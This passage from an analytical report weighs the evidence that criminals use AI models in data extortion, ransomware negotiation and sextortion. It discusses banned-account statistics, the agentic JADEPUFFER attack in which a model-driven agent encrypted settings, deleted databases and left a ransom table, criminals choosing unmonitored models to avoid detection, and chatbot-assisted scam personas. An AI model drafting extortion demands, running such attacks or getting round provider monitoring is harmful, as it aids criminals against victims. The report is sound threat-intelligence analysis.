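A share of accounts would be more useful, and the closest one in the study is the 22.5% of accounts, or about 187, that used a model for what Guru and colleagues call the "privilege escalation and impact stages". This can't be read as the share that asked for a ransom note, because privilege escalation means gaining more control over a system than the attacker started with, which has nothing to do with demanding money. The wording also leaves unclear whether 22.5% is the combined figure or applies to each stage separately.

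ATT&CK has a narrower category, financial theft (T1657). The written study gives no count for it, and a count would still be too broad to show how common demand-writing is. MITRE uses the category, which has no subcategories, for extortion, email fraud, bank hacking, investment scams and cryptocurrency theft. Of the 28 groups, campaigns and pieces of malware it lists as examples, 13 involve extortion, and most of the others target cryptocurrency.

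Some of the work behind a tailored demand may not appear under ATT&CK's impact category. In GTG-2002, Claude sorted stolen records and read the victims' financial accounts to decide what they could pay. ATT&CK lists collecting the files as a technique, but has no obvious place for reading them to set a ransom.

Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts had used a model to develop malware, and 55.9% had used one to collect data from compromised systems. The second figure matters for extortion because stolen data can become leverage. But it is weak evidence of what happened next, since a thief can sell the data, use it to break into something else, or write the ransom note without a model's help.

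### Why the percentages are not crime rates

According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the 832 accounts are a subset of those the company banned during the year, chosen because there was enough detail to assess their techniques. The report doesn't give the total number of banned accounts. The subset is not a random sample, and accounts with a lot of detail may belong to people who used Claude for longer or for more stages of an attack. If so, the sample could overstate the share of banned users who reached the point of demanding money.

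The study covers only bans for cyber misuse, which probably biases the figure the other way. Someone who already has compromising photographs or a business partner's secrets can commit blackmail without hacking anything. If Anthropic banned such a person under a different rule, the study wouldn't include the account, even if Claude had written threats for them.

Anthropic also has to notice misuse before it can ban anyone, and its automated safeguards and investigators may both be better at spotting malware than extortion letters. A request for code that steals passwords is suspicious in itself, but a request to make a message about a payment deadline sound firmer could come from almost anyone. Anthropic was therefore probably most likely to miss criminals who used Claude only to word their demands.

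An account also doesn't always correspond to one criminal. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Neither case involved extortion, but the same practices would distort a count of extortionists based on accounts.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A similar rise in recorded extortion could mean that more criminals were asking for help writing demands, or that Anthropic had got better at finding them.

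Anthropic's data doesn't include criminals who use another company's model or run one themselves. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, expect some attackers to move to models they can run without a provider watching. Their employer, Vectra, sells tools for detecting intruders inside networks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the limits of developers' monitoring, but Anthropic still can't count prompts that never reach it. An extortionist who expects a refusal or a ban has a reason to choose a model that no provider monitors, which would make extortion look rarer in Anthropic's data than it is.

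Developers also select which cases to publish, and a short threat typed into a chatbot is unlikely to be striking enough for a report like Anthropic's September one. Two of the six groups profiled in that report's cyber section are extortion cases, but this proportion mostly reflects which cases Anthropic chose to describe. It is not evidence that a third of the people who misuse Anthropic's models for cybercrime are extortionists.

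Pooling data from many organisations helps with some of these problems. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) draws on incident responders, forensics firms, police and insurers, and contrasts this breadth with reports that cover only one security company's cases. Anthropic contributed 11 months of its misuse data to the full Verizon report. But combining these sources doesn't reveal which ransom notes came from a model, because the insurer may have the note while the developer has the prompt.

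Comparing ransom notes from victims with Claude's output would be more informative, because a match would show that Claude had written a demand that someone received. Anthropic did something similar in one of its influence cases, where it found a propaganda post on Sputnik Africa's X account that was identical to text Claude had generated. Anthropic's September report contains no such comparison for extortion.

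## What investigators of real attacks found in AI-written demands

Without the prompts, investigators of real attacks have to look for other signs that a model wrote a demand, such as how fast the replies came, what the attack code looked like or what the criminals said about themselves.

### A drunken threat video and a steady negotiator

Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, published on February 17, 2026, describes an unsophisticated criminal who had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for making money from it. The criminal used a language model to script an extortion strategy with deadlines and pressure tactics, then recorded a threat video in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script word for word from a screen. Unit 42 called this "vibe extortion", and Infosecurity Magazine then used the phrase in the headline *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion"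 Attacks*.

Unit 42 concluded that AI "just made them look professional enough to be dangerous". The video can't have looked very professional, and the danger came from the stolen data, which the criminal apparently had before asking for a script. A copied template could also have supplied the deadlines and threats, so the model probably just saved the criminal the work of finding one and adapting it to be read aloud.

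Unit 42 doesn't explain how it knew that a model had written the script. A video of someone reading from a screen doesn't show who wrote the words. Investigators might have recovered the chat, or the criminal might have admitted using a model, but readers can't check this from the account. It also leaves out the sum, the name of the model and whether the victim paid.

In another case, Unit 42's negotiators noticed that the other side's replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar, rhythm and turnaround time. People who negotiate for days get tired, hand over to colleagues and make new mistakes, so a long exchange without such variation is a reason to suspect automation. A single ransom note can't provide this kind of evidence. Unit 42 points out that even partial automation would let a gang run more negotiations at once.

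But Unit 42 describes the pattern only as "consistent with templated or AI-assisted messaging", so the gang may have been pasting in stock answers. Elsewhere in the report, it describes ransomware groups with defined roles and repeatable negotiation playbooks, which could produce the same pattern. Unit 42 was less careful in the PDF edition, where it headed the case "The AI Negotiator".

### FulcrumSec explains its price

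The data extortion group FulcrumSec has been active since September 2025. It uses exposed or stolen credentials to get into companies' cloud storage and databases, then copies data without encrypting anything. GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) counts 21 victims claimed by the group and describes one negotiation in detail.

The victim in that negotiation held its customers' records in several complex databases. FulcrumSec sent a message explaining how to link them into a complete profile of each person, and GuidePoint published a re-creation of it with the identifying details removed. According to the message, nearly every table shared one key, so anyone with a customer's identifying number could find that customer's driving licence, bank account, income and loan history. Some tables held the identifying numbers only as hashes, scrambled values that a thief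 can't directly reverse, but there were so few possible numbers that the group could hash them all and look for matches. FulcrumSec credited the company with protecting its passwords properly but blamed it for not protecting everything else as carefully.

After this explanation, the company could no longer try to bargain the price down by arguing that the tables were meaningless when separated from each other, or that scrambling had protected the most sensitive numbers. The explanation also made the group's claim of leverage much more specific than a list of stolen files would have.

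GuidePoint writes that most gangs set their ransoms using business information from sites such as Crunchbase and ZoomInfo. FulcrumSec instead told the victim what data it had and why that data justified the sum. GuidePoint thinks this gave the group a firm position that it had little incentive to abandon, but doesn't report the sum or the outcome. In GTG-2002, Claude based the ransoms mainly on the victims' finances.

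GuidePoint thinks FulcrumSec used a model because the analysis was more complex than the group's known abilities would suggest, the language was unusually precise, and the negotiation was short. It reasons that untangling the databases would have taken inside knowledge, a long period of concentrated work, or AI, and that the group didn't have time for the work.

This is a reasonable inference, but GuidePoint's own evidence weakens it. In the re-created message, FulcrumSec calls the linking "trivial" because the company's engineers had built the shared key into the design. If that was true, a competent database specialist might have spotted the key quickly. The language is also a doubtful clue. GuidePoint contrasts it with the English of non-native speakers, but elsewhere notes the group's British spellings and suggests that the group may include English speakers.

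FulcrumSec's own statements are more direct evidence. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, reports that the group broke into the technology company Avnet in October 2025. The group then claimed it had used an OpenAI key stolen from Avnet to have ChatGPT summarise the company's data. FulcrumSec also gave vx-underground, an X account that follows malware, a report explaining its motives and logo, with a full list of the files and a breakdown of their contents. vx-underground joked that the group had done all the research and writing for it.

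FulcrumSec's claim about ChatGPT concerns summarising data rather than writing to the victim. It could be a boast, but the group had little to gain from inventing it, and it fits GuidePoint's observation that the group's leak site and messages seem to rely heavily on AI summaries. Reports like the one on Avnet are not demands, but they make demands more effective. A journalist who receives a finished summary can publish quickly, which makes the threat of exposure more believable.

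### The $25 million demand to Novo Nordisk

FulcrumSec's best-known target is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. In June 2026 the group told the blog DataBreaches.net that it had stolen 1.3 terabytes of data (700,717 files) and had first demanded $25 million. According to Uren, the stolen data supposedly included five undisclosed drug programmes and private AI models for drug discovery. FulcrumSec said it had used a team of AI agents to analyse those models, and that the data could save a competitor three to five years of work.

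That last estimate makes the $25 million price look small, since a rival would presumably pay a lot for three years of drug development. But nobody outside the group has shown how FulcrumSec arrived at the estimate, and a competitor could hardly use stolen research openly. FulcrumSec also described Novo Nordisk's security as "absolutely catastrophic". Uren suspects this was meant to interest class-action lawyers, so that the company would have to weigh the ransom against the cost of being sued.

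According to Claims Journal's *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk And Attempted Extortion* (2026), the group said it would not share data on thousands of employees and physicians, about 11,500 pseudonymised trial patients, or software that interacts with factory machinery. It called this a "harm-reduction strategy". Thomas Willkan of the security firm Lab-1, who has tracked the group, told the outlet that the group's claims are usually "quite legit".

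The demand seems to have failed. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* reports that the company allegedly refused to pay, and that FulcrumSec then published 264 gigabytes of data. A later release, described in Paubox's *Fulcrumsec leaks Novo Nordisk's alleged AI and ML ecosystem*, supposedly contained 30 AI models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of microscope images. Information Age also mentions a separate $50 million demand to Novo Nordisk at about the same time.

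It's also unclear how much of the demand a model wrote. FulcrumSec credited AI agents with the analysis, and Uren describes the group's AI-generated reports as a way to pressure victims. Neither account shows that a model chose the $25 million figure or drafted the ransom message.

### A gang's lawyers and a gang's chatbot

DragonForce provides ransomware as a service, supplying tools to "affiliates" who carry out attacks and share the proceeds. GuidePoint reports that the group has claimed in negotiations and in advertisements for affiliates that it has lawyers on staff. The claim suggests to victims that DragonForce knows which reporting rules they must follow and how much a leak could cost them in court.

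GuidePoint considers the claim to have a lawyer almost certainly false and concludes that the "lawyer" is a language model. A model could fill the role, since it can write a plausible paragraph about European data protection law in seconds, but a gang could also lie about having a lawyer without using a model. Detailed legal arguments in the negotiations would be better evidence, especially if they contained the invented citations that models sometimes produce. GuidePoint says it has observed DragonForce using language models, but it publishes no such arguments and doesn't explain what it observed.

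GLOBAL, another ransomware service, appeared in June 2025 and openly offers an AI negotiator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*, which draws on a report by the company Picus Security, describes the group's negotiation page. The page prompts victims to upload a sample of an encrypted file, and an AI chatbot automates the conversation and applies psychological pressure. The security firm EclecticIQ, cited by CyberInsider, found that the bots were meant to help affiliates who don't speak English press for seven-figure sums.

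The gang advertises its chatbot as AI, so investigators don't have to guess from the style, but it's unclear whether the chatbot works as claimed. Quorum Cyber, a British security company, calls it a significant development "if operational as advertised". Ransomware sellers, like any software company, have reason to promise features that attract customers. A simple menu of prepared answers could also greet a victim and ask for a file. Without transcripts, outsiders can't tell how much of a negotiation the chatbot handles before a person takes over.

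Quorum Cyber adds that investigators could learn less from a negotiation if a chatbot conducts it. A human negotiator may reveal a time zone, an argument within the gang or a willingness to accept a smaller ransom, but a chatbot can't reveal these details if it has no information about its operators.

### JADEPUFFER: an agent that left its note in a database

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that left traces of the language model used in it. Michael Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, the cloud security company that named the attack's operator JADEPUFFER. He called the attack the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", meaning an extortion operation driven by a language model from beginning to end.

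The agent broke into an internet-connected server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. From there it attacked its real target, a separate production server with a database, and logged in as the database's most powerful user. Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from.

The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, settings that other software needs in order to run, and deleted the originals and their history. It added the extortion demand to the database as a new table named README_RANSOM, containing a message, a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later it rewrote the message to include the exact number of encrypted items. It then deleted whole databases, citing one database's size in its code as a reason for choosing it.

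The demand in the code Clark published lacks the usual sum, deadline and proof that the attacker could restore anything. The attacker told the victim that customer data and personal information were encrypted along with the settings, but the published code encrypts only the settings. The message also named a stronger type of encryption than the database uses by default. According to a comment in the code, the attacker had already backed up the databases it was about to delete, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

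The agent also made it impossible, or at least very difficult, for the operator to restore the victim's settings after payment. It generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim couldn't have recovered the settings even by paying. The key might survive in a log of the agent's session, since the agent evidently read the output of its other commands, but the published code included nothing to return the key to a victim who paid.

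The Bitcoin address is also used in developer documentation as an example of one of Bitcoin's address formats, and it will have appeared many times in a language model's training data. Clark suggests that the model may have reproduced it from memory, in which case any payment would have gone to a stranger. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin across 737 transactions, and its owner immediately moves every deposit elsewhere. The operator could therefore have supplied the address deliberately. Clark can't tell which happened, because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions.

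Clark lists four "independent lines of evidence" that a model ran the attack. The unresolved address is one of them, which is odd, since one of his two explanations for it is that a person supplied it. The others are stronger:

- The attack code was full of comments explaining why each step was worth taking. People rarely annotate commands they intend to use once, but language models do so by default.
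- After a failed login, the agent found the likely cause and issued a 15-line correction 31 seconds later. It repeatedly fixed errors in ways that depended on understanding what had gone wrong.
- It read text planted on the target in ordinary language and acted on it in a way that would make no sense for a scanning program. It did this again in sessions weeks apart.

These clues come from the attack rather than the wording of the ransom note. But the same stream of code inserted the note, so they are much stronger evidence of AI involvement in the demand than fluent English would be. The operator could still have supplied the wording in the agent's instructions.

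In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, argues that a human directed the model in this case and that second-hand reports had overlooked this person. Sysdig had named the operator JADEPUFFER, but others were applying the name to the agent. Walton thinks the operator was unskilled because they had a model encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key. He also writes that the operator "didn’t provide their bitcoin address", but Clark's evidence is not strong enough to be certain of this.

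Clark and Walton mostly disagree about what autonomy means. Clark's evidence is about how the attack was carried out, with the agent picking its next step and repairing its own mistakes faster than a person could. Walton is talking about who decided to commit the crime, and Clark doesn't claim that the agent did. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Richard Emerson, a senior intelligence manager, calls what is probably the same case "not fully autonomous" but says it operated from end to end. None of this shows who decided on the demand. A person may have written its wording and chosen the wallet, or may have told the agent to extort the victim and let it work out how.

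JADEPUFFER corrected its main faults within weeks, although ZeroFox, another security firm, expected autonomous agents to keep producing "operationally broken extortion demands". Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that the operator returned to the same Langflow server in July with a purpose-built ransomware program aimed at AI models and training data. This time the program locked the encryption keys with a built-in public key, so whoever held the matching private key could decrypt the files. The contact address was the same as before, so the model probably had not invented that part of the first note.

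The new note was far more conventional. It gave the victim seven days, warned against recovery tools and asked the victim to write in for payment instructions, so it no longer needed a Bitcoin address. Clark found no sign of data theft in the session, and the program couldn't send files anywhere, so the encrypted files were the only leverage. This note was more usable than the earlier one, but there is less evidence that a model wrote it. Clark offers none, and the note reads like many older ones.

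### What the clues can establish

According to GuidePoint, mistakes typical of non-native English speakers used to give investigators a rough idea of where a gang came from, and even machine translation left recognisable signs. Language models remove many of these mistakes, so investigators lose a clue to the author's origin. The absence of mistakes is also not a reliable sign that AI wrote the demand.

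| Case | Main clue that a model was involved | What else could explain it | Payment reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat video | None given for the script's authorship | A script by a person, or a template | No |
| Steady negotiator | Even tone and reply times | Stock answers | No |
| FulcrumSec | Complex analysis done quickly, plus the group's own claims | A skilled analyst, or boasting | Novo Nordisk reportedly refused |
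| DragonForce | A claim to employ lawyers | An ordinary bluff | No |
| GLOBAL | The gang's description of its chatbot | Prepared replies, or exaggerated advertising | No |
| JADEPUFFER | Commented code, rapid repairs, response to planted text | A person may have supplied the note's contents | No |

The payments column may be incomplete, because victims rarely announce that they have paid. Uren says FulcrumSec and DragonForce both sometimes get paid, but no investigator has publicly linked a payment in any of these cases to something a model wrote.

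### Whether AI-written demands earn more

None of the main payment statistics separates demands written with an AI model from the rest, so they can show only whether extortion became more profitable while criminals were adopting AI. Unit 42's figures from its own 2024 and 2025 cases appear at first to show that it did.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median initial demand | $1.25 million | $1.5 million |
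| Median payment, among those who paid | $267,500 | $500,000 |
| Demand as a share of the victim's estimated revenue | 2% | 0.55% |
| Payment as a share of the victim's estimated revenue | 0.6% | 0.26% |
| Median reduction through negotiation | 53% | 61% |

Demands rose in dollars but fell sharply as a share of victims' revenue, which suggests that the victims in Unit 42's cases were larger companies in 2025. Unit 42 also suggests that gangs are researching what victims can afford and asking for less in the hope of getting paid. A language model would be useful for that research, but Unit 42 doesn't attribute the change to AI. The $25 million demand to Novo Nordisk fits the pattern, since it was well below 0.55% of the company's annual sales, which run to tens of billions of dollars.

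Unit 42 found that victims are winning larger reductions in ransom demands. If models were making criminals better negotiators in general, the reductions should be getting smaller. This is weak evidence, because victims are also hiring better negotiators and perhaps only a few of the gangs used AI, but it doesn't support the idea that AI has shifted negotiations in the criminals' favour.

The share of victims who pay has also been falling, at least among clients of Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims. Coveware's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports a drop from 77% in 2019 to 23% in the first quarter of 2026. Its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share reached a record low in the next quarter, and that only 15% of victims paid when criminals had stolen data without encrypting it. A model's ability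 to read files and write a persuasive letter ought to help most in these data-theft cases.

Other counts differ. A survey in Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted had paid, close to the average of the previous four years. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports that the share of ransomware victims who paid rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, based on more than 800 incidents handled by the consultancies S-RM and FGS. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* puts the share who paid at a record low of 28% and reports that criminals' traceable cryptocurrency income fell 8% to $820 million. Flashpoint's figures appear to come from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments.

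The firms count different victims. Those in the Sophos figure had lost access to their data, which is a stronger reason to pay than a threatened leak, and Coveware's clients have professional help. S-RM and FGS's 24% is close to Coveware's recent figures, though the two trends move in opposite directions. The figures vary enough that anyone could pick one to argue that AI is or isn't making extortion profitable.

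Large payments can also be misleading evidence about AI-written demands. The average payment Coveware recorded nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, to $1,880,612, while the median halved to $150,000. A few large data-extortion payments caused most of the gap, and Coveware traces much of it to Silent Ransom, a group that targets law firms. Its members call employees while pretending to be IT staff, and have walked into offices to copy files from computers. Coveware attributes the large sums to the sensitivity of the legal records and doesn't mention AI-written demands.

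Other evidence also suggests that leverage matters more than wording. Coveware found that gangs that encrypt files bring in most of the payments, because a company that can't operate is under more pressure than one facing embarrassment. GuidePoint identified 78 payments to Akira, a large ransomware gang, in the first half of 2025, worth more than $42 million, but only 39 in the same period a year later, worth $8.7 million. It blames the fall mainly on the lack of another security flaw that Akira could exploit on a large scale. Qilin, another large gang, listed 659 victims on its leak site, up from 326 a year earlier, but the number of payments it received fell from 65 to 43. GuidePoint suspects that many of the attacks did too little damage to make paying necessary.

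Better wording from a model also doesn't make a criminal's promise more reliable. When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware describes a newer case, in which data belonging to customers of Klue, a business software company, was stolen in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid for the data to be deleted, but a separate criminal group then turned out to still have samples and the victims' names. Unit 42 found that criminals kept 68% of the promises they made in its 2025 cases, but it counts "allegedly deleting stolen data" as a kept promise.

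Uren mentions two hackers whose skills were the opposite of FulcrumSec's. One used several language models to break into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. The other, in Ethiopia, broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. Both struggled to make money from their access. They evidently had access to models, which can write ransom notes, so the lack of a well-worded demand was probably not their only problem. An extortionist also has to choose victims who can pay, convince them that the threat is real and collect the money safely.

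Uren concludes that technically minded criminals use AI to hack while sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. This distinction rests on only a few cases, and FulcrumSec and DragonForce might have been paid without using AI. Uren also describes a different way to profit from AI, which is to reach more victims. The ransomware groups INC and Lynx have been linked to a campaign that used AI to collect passwords on a large scale, and the extra victims could make up for a lower payment rate. Passable demands that take little effort to write would suit that approach even if each one earned no more than one written by a person.

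### "Force multiplier" or modest help

In its 2026 report, Unit 42 calls AI a "force multiplier" for attackers and states that it improves their success rates at every stage. Its evidence on extortion is mainly the threat video and the steady negotiator. These could support a claim that AI saves criminals time, but not one about success, since Unit 42 doesn't report the outcome of either.

Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, has since been more cautious. He says in *AI, Automation and Attacks* that Unit 42 has not observed a meaningful shift in capabilities from AI-enabled attacks, and that these campaigns look more prominent in the media than they are in practice. He expects this to change as more criminals adopt the tools. His view is compatible with the earlier "force multiplier" claim if the term only means doing familiar things faster, but most readers will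 probably take it to mean more.

GuidePoint writes that the feared wave of catastrophic "AI-native" attacks "remains largely unrealized", and that criminals mostly use AI as other people do, to get through repetitive work. It sees a partial exception in negotiations, where it thinks language models give criminals a "structural advantage" by removing language barriers and making them sound more professional. This claim is about how the messages read, and GuidePoint's payment figures for Akira and Qilin can't be used to test it, because GuidePoint doesn't report whether either gang used a model to negotiate.

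A much larger figure circulated in 2025, when *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. MIT withdrew the paper after security researchers criticized its methods. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Even a sound count of this kind would not measure AI-written demands, because it would include every attack by a gang that had once used a chatbot to fix some code. GuidePoint counted 91 active ransomware and extortion groups in the second quarter of 2026, and its case studies of AI in negotiations cover two of them.

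## Sextortion scripts: what is documented and what is inferred

The demands in the last two sections mostly went to organisations, some of which had professional negotiators to read them. Sextortion messages usually reach one person, often a teenager, in a private chat, and few outsiders ever see them. Criminals could use AI to run the false persona that wins the victim's trust, translate messages, fabricate sexual images and write the threat. Developers have good evidence of the first two uses, though it comes from romance scams. Police and child-protection groups have documented fabricated images. The idea that language models write the threats is almost entirely an inference, and no AI developer appears to have published a case in which its model wrote one.

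### Threats copied from a script

Sextortionists were copying their threats from each other before chatbots could write them. *A Digital Pandemic* (Raffile, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2024) traced the scripts to the Yahoo Boys, a loose network of West African scammers, mostly in Nigeria. Members posted guides on TikTok, YouTube and the document-sharing site Scribd that explained how to set up a fake account, find targets, threaten them and collect the money. The most popular scripts had been public since 2021, and by January 2024 this material had more than half a million views.

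Criminals also used the scripts as written. Victims in a Reddit support forum often reported receiving the same messages word for word. The same material appears in court filings against Olamide Shanu, a Nigerian man whom US prosecutors indicted in November 2023 over a sextortion scheme that allegedly took in more than $2.5 million in Bitcoin.

*Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) covers sextortion reports from sample periods between August 2020 and August 2023. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, worked on it with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child exploitation in the United States. Some threats recurred word for word in four or more reports. Of the reports with chat logs, 38% contained claims that exposure would ruin the victim's life or have some other exaggerated effect. Far fewer contained demands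 for constant contact (8%), deadlines (7%), threats of jail or false accusations (3%), or claims that the money was for a good cause, such as a sick relative (3%).

The scripts have most of the parts of a ransom note. Criminals prove their leverage by sending the victim a screenshot of the victim's Instagram followers or a draft message to a friend or relative. They threaten expulsion from school or arrest, and promise to delete the pictures after payment. Raffile and colleagues found that criminals commonly broke this promise and put victims who paid on weekly or monthly payment plans.

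A language model has less to do in sextortion than in GTG-2002, where Claude read stolen files to work out what would hurt each organisation. A sextortionist needs an image and a list of people the victim knows. At the time of the study, Instagram showed that list to any account the victim accepted as a follower.

The threats didn't need polished English either. Several of the repeated phrases Thorn lists contain obvious grammatical mistakes. Even so, Raffile and colleagues report that by January 2024 at least 21 young people had died by suicide in cases linked to the surge in sextortion.

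The surge also began too early for chatbots to have caused it. Thorn dates it to the beginning of 2022, and Raffile and colleagues cite an NCMEC figure that reports of financial sextortion of children rose by 7,200% between 2021 and 2022. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022. Raffile and colleagues call a later tenfold increase a "direct result" of the shared scripts and videos. Their evidence shows that the scripts circulated and criminals used them, but it can't separate the effect of the scripts from that of experienced scammers moving into a more profitable crime.

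Criminals could use a model to paraphrase each threat and get past a filter that looks for exact matches. Raffile and colleagues urged Instagram and Snapchat to detect the known scripts automatically, but found that the platforms hadn't yet blocked scripts that had been public for more than two years, so criminals had little reason to reword them.

### Personas and translation

In a romance scam, the criminal wins the victim's affection and then asks for money, usually without making threats. The early conversation can closely resemble the one a sextortionist uses to get a picture.

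Anthropic described a Telegram bot for romance scammers in its August 2025 report, after a lead from an independent researcher. The bot gave users access to several companies' models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies. It offered replies for different stages of a scam and supported several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Other models improved the profile pictures. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the bot to compliment a potential victim.

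The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of them chose Claude or defrauded someone. Anthropic describes emotional manipulation but no threats to release sexual images.

The fake dating service that OpenAI reported in February 2026 came closer to sextortion in its early stages. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, automated replies and people using ChatGPT continued the conversation in increasingly sexual language. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "missions".

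As far as OpenAI reports, these scammers used invented fees rather than threats to get money, and blocked a victim once he had paid as much as he could. A sextortionist could have used the same conversation to ask for a sexual picture, and would then have had a reason to keep in touch and demand more.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a clearer example of a model playing a character. In a scam probably run from Cambodia, the operators had ChatGPT write biographies for fake investment experts. They often pasted what appeared to be messages from their targets and asked the model to continue the conversation as the fake person. The same method would work for a fake teenager, though a model might refuse if the user made the purpose clear or the conversation became sexual.

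OpenAI also banned accounts in a scam very likely run from Nigeria. Thorn links most financial sextortion to Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, but these users wanted advice on advertising a fake investment scheme to wealthy people in Latin America.

Translation is the best-documented use. OpenAI found that scammers mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation. OpenAI (2025) describes an earlier romance and investment scam in which people who apparently spoke Chinese used its models to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. Anthropic's September 2026 report mentions a network of fake dating apps, but as a means of fraud.

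Sextortionists already worked in many languages. Thorn found that 36% of the sextortion reports with chat logs involved a language other than English, most often French, followed by Tagalog, Spanish and German. Criminals in Côte d'Ivoire wouldn't have needed a translator for French, which is the official language there. Others could have used older translation software. A language model probably makes the flirtation sound more natural, which matters while the victim is still deciding whether the other person is real.

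Translation is also the most likely way for a model to produce a sexual threat that never appears in a published case. A scammer who uses a chatbot to translate the flirtation could easily have it translate the threat too, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports this in these cases.

The Star's *US man used AI chatbots to cyberstalk women for 7 years, feds say* (2024) reports the arrest of James Florence Jr., a Massachusetts man charged with cyberstalking, not extortion. Prosecutors accused him of posting women's personal information and altered photos online and using chatbots to pretend to be people.

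### Fabricated images

Fabricated images leave better evidence than AI-written text because the victim receives the picture and knows whether it is real. The FBI reported an increase in sextortion using fake images in 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Teenagers targeted in sextortion scams*. Criminals made the images, some with AI, from social media posts, pictures the victim had sent, or recordings of video chats.

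Raffile and colleagues describe apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a nude. They cite a Houston crime-reporting charity that heard in October 2022 from at least eight mothers whose teenage sons had been targeted with such pictures. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC says in Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) that scammers now send AI-made explicit images to children who have never spoken to them or sent them a photo. John Burnett, the father of a boy who died after a sextortion threat, told CBS News that the criminals "don't need the photos to be real".

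Such images were uncommon in Thorn's sample. Only 31% of the reports explained how the criminal got the image. In 11% of those, or about 3% of all the reports, the child said the image was fake. In most of these cases, the criminal hadn't used AI and had put an ordinary photo of the child next to a faceless nude of someone else, then claimed that the child had sent both. The sample ended in August 2023, before many of today's image tools existed, so the share made with AI has probably grown. Thorn also warns that some children may say an image is fake because they expect less blame than if they admit sending it.

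Fabricating the picture can reduce how much a sextortionist has to write. The criminal doesn't need a convincing persona or a long conversation to get a real one, so the threat can be the first message.

Yahoo Boys have also fabricated news reports. A WIRED article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes videos in which a news anchor accuses the victim of a crime. Some of the anchors looked AI-generated, but WIRED couldn't determine which software the criminals had used. Some of the tools recommended in their tutorials were simple meme generators. One tutorial suggested headlines and named 17 news outlets to imitate. Another criminal shared a video of a folder containing blackmail scripts and tutorials for making the fake news. These criminals apparently used AI for some of the images, but took at least some of the text from ready-made scripts.

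Adults face similar threats from people acting alone. Fox 2 Detroit's *Oakland County man charged after making AI porn of influencer* describes a man who allegedly sent a woman an album of AI-generated nudes of her and threatened to post them if she didn't reply. He wanted attention rather than money, and he allegedly used AI to make the images.

### Who writes the threat

The evidence cited for criminals using chatbots in sextortion often concerns other uses of AI. Neowin, a technology news site, reported that Raffile and colleagues had found criminals using generative AI "like ChatGPT" to target children. Their study lists two uses of AI in sextortion, making nude images and making fake profiles more convincing, but not writing threats. It reports that AI appears in "a fraction" of large-scale operations.

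The FBI's December 2024 warning, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, explains that AI saves criminals time and corrects mistakes that might otherwise alert a victim. CyberInsider lists sextortion among the crimes the warning covers. But the warning addresses many crimes and many kinds of AI, so it doesn't establish that criminals use text models to write sextortion threats. Correct grammar is also less useful once the threat begins, because errors that could expose a fake girlfriend are little comfort to someone whose picture the sender already has.

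One US indictment involving threats against women does mention a chatbot. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*, a Pittsburgh man accused of harassing 11 women treated ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend", and its replies encouraged him to continue with a podcast full of threats. If the allegation is true, it is serious, but encouraging a stalker is different from drafting a demand for him.

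OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the nearest published example from a developer. After a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network in Cambodia that ran several kinds of scam. Some of its members posed as police and told people they had to pay fines for serious crimes. The network used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets and to create images of forged documents, including legal notices. Raffile and colleagues found that some sextortionists used a similar trick, contacting victims from a second phone number, pretending to be police and offering to "settle" the case for money.

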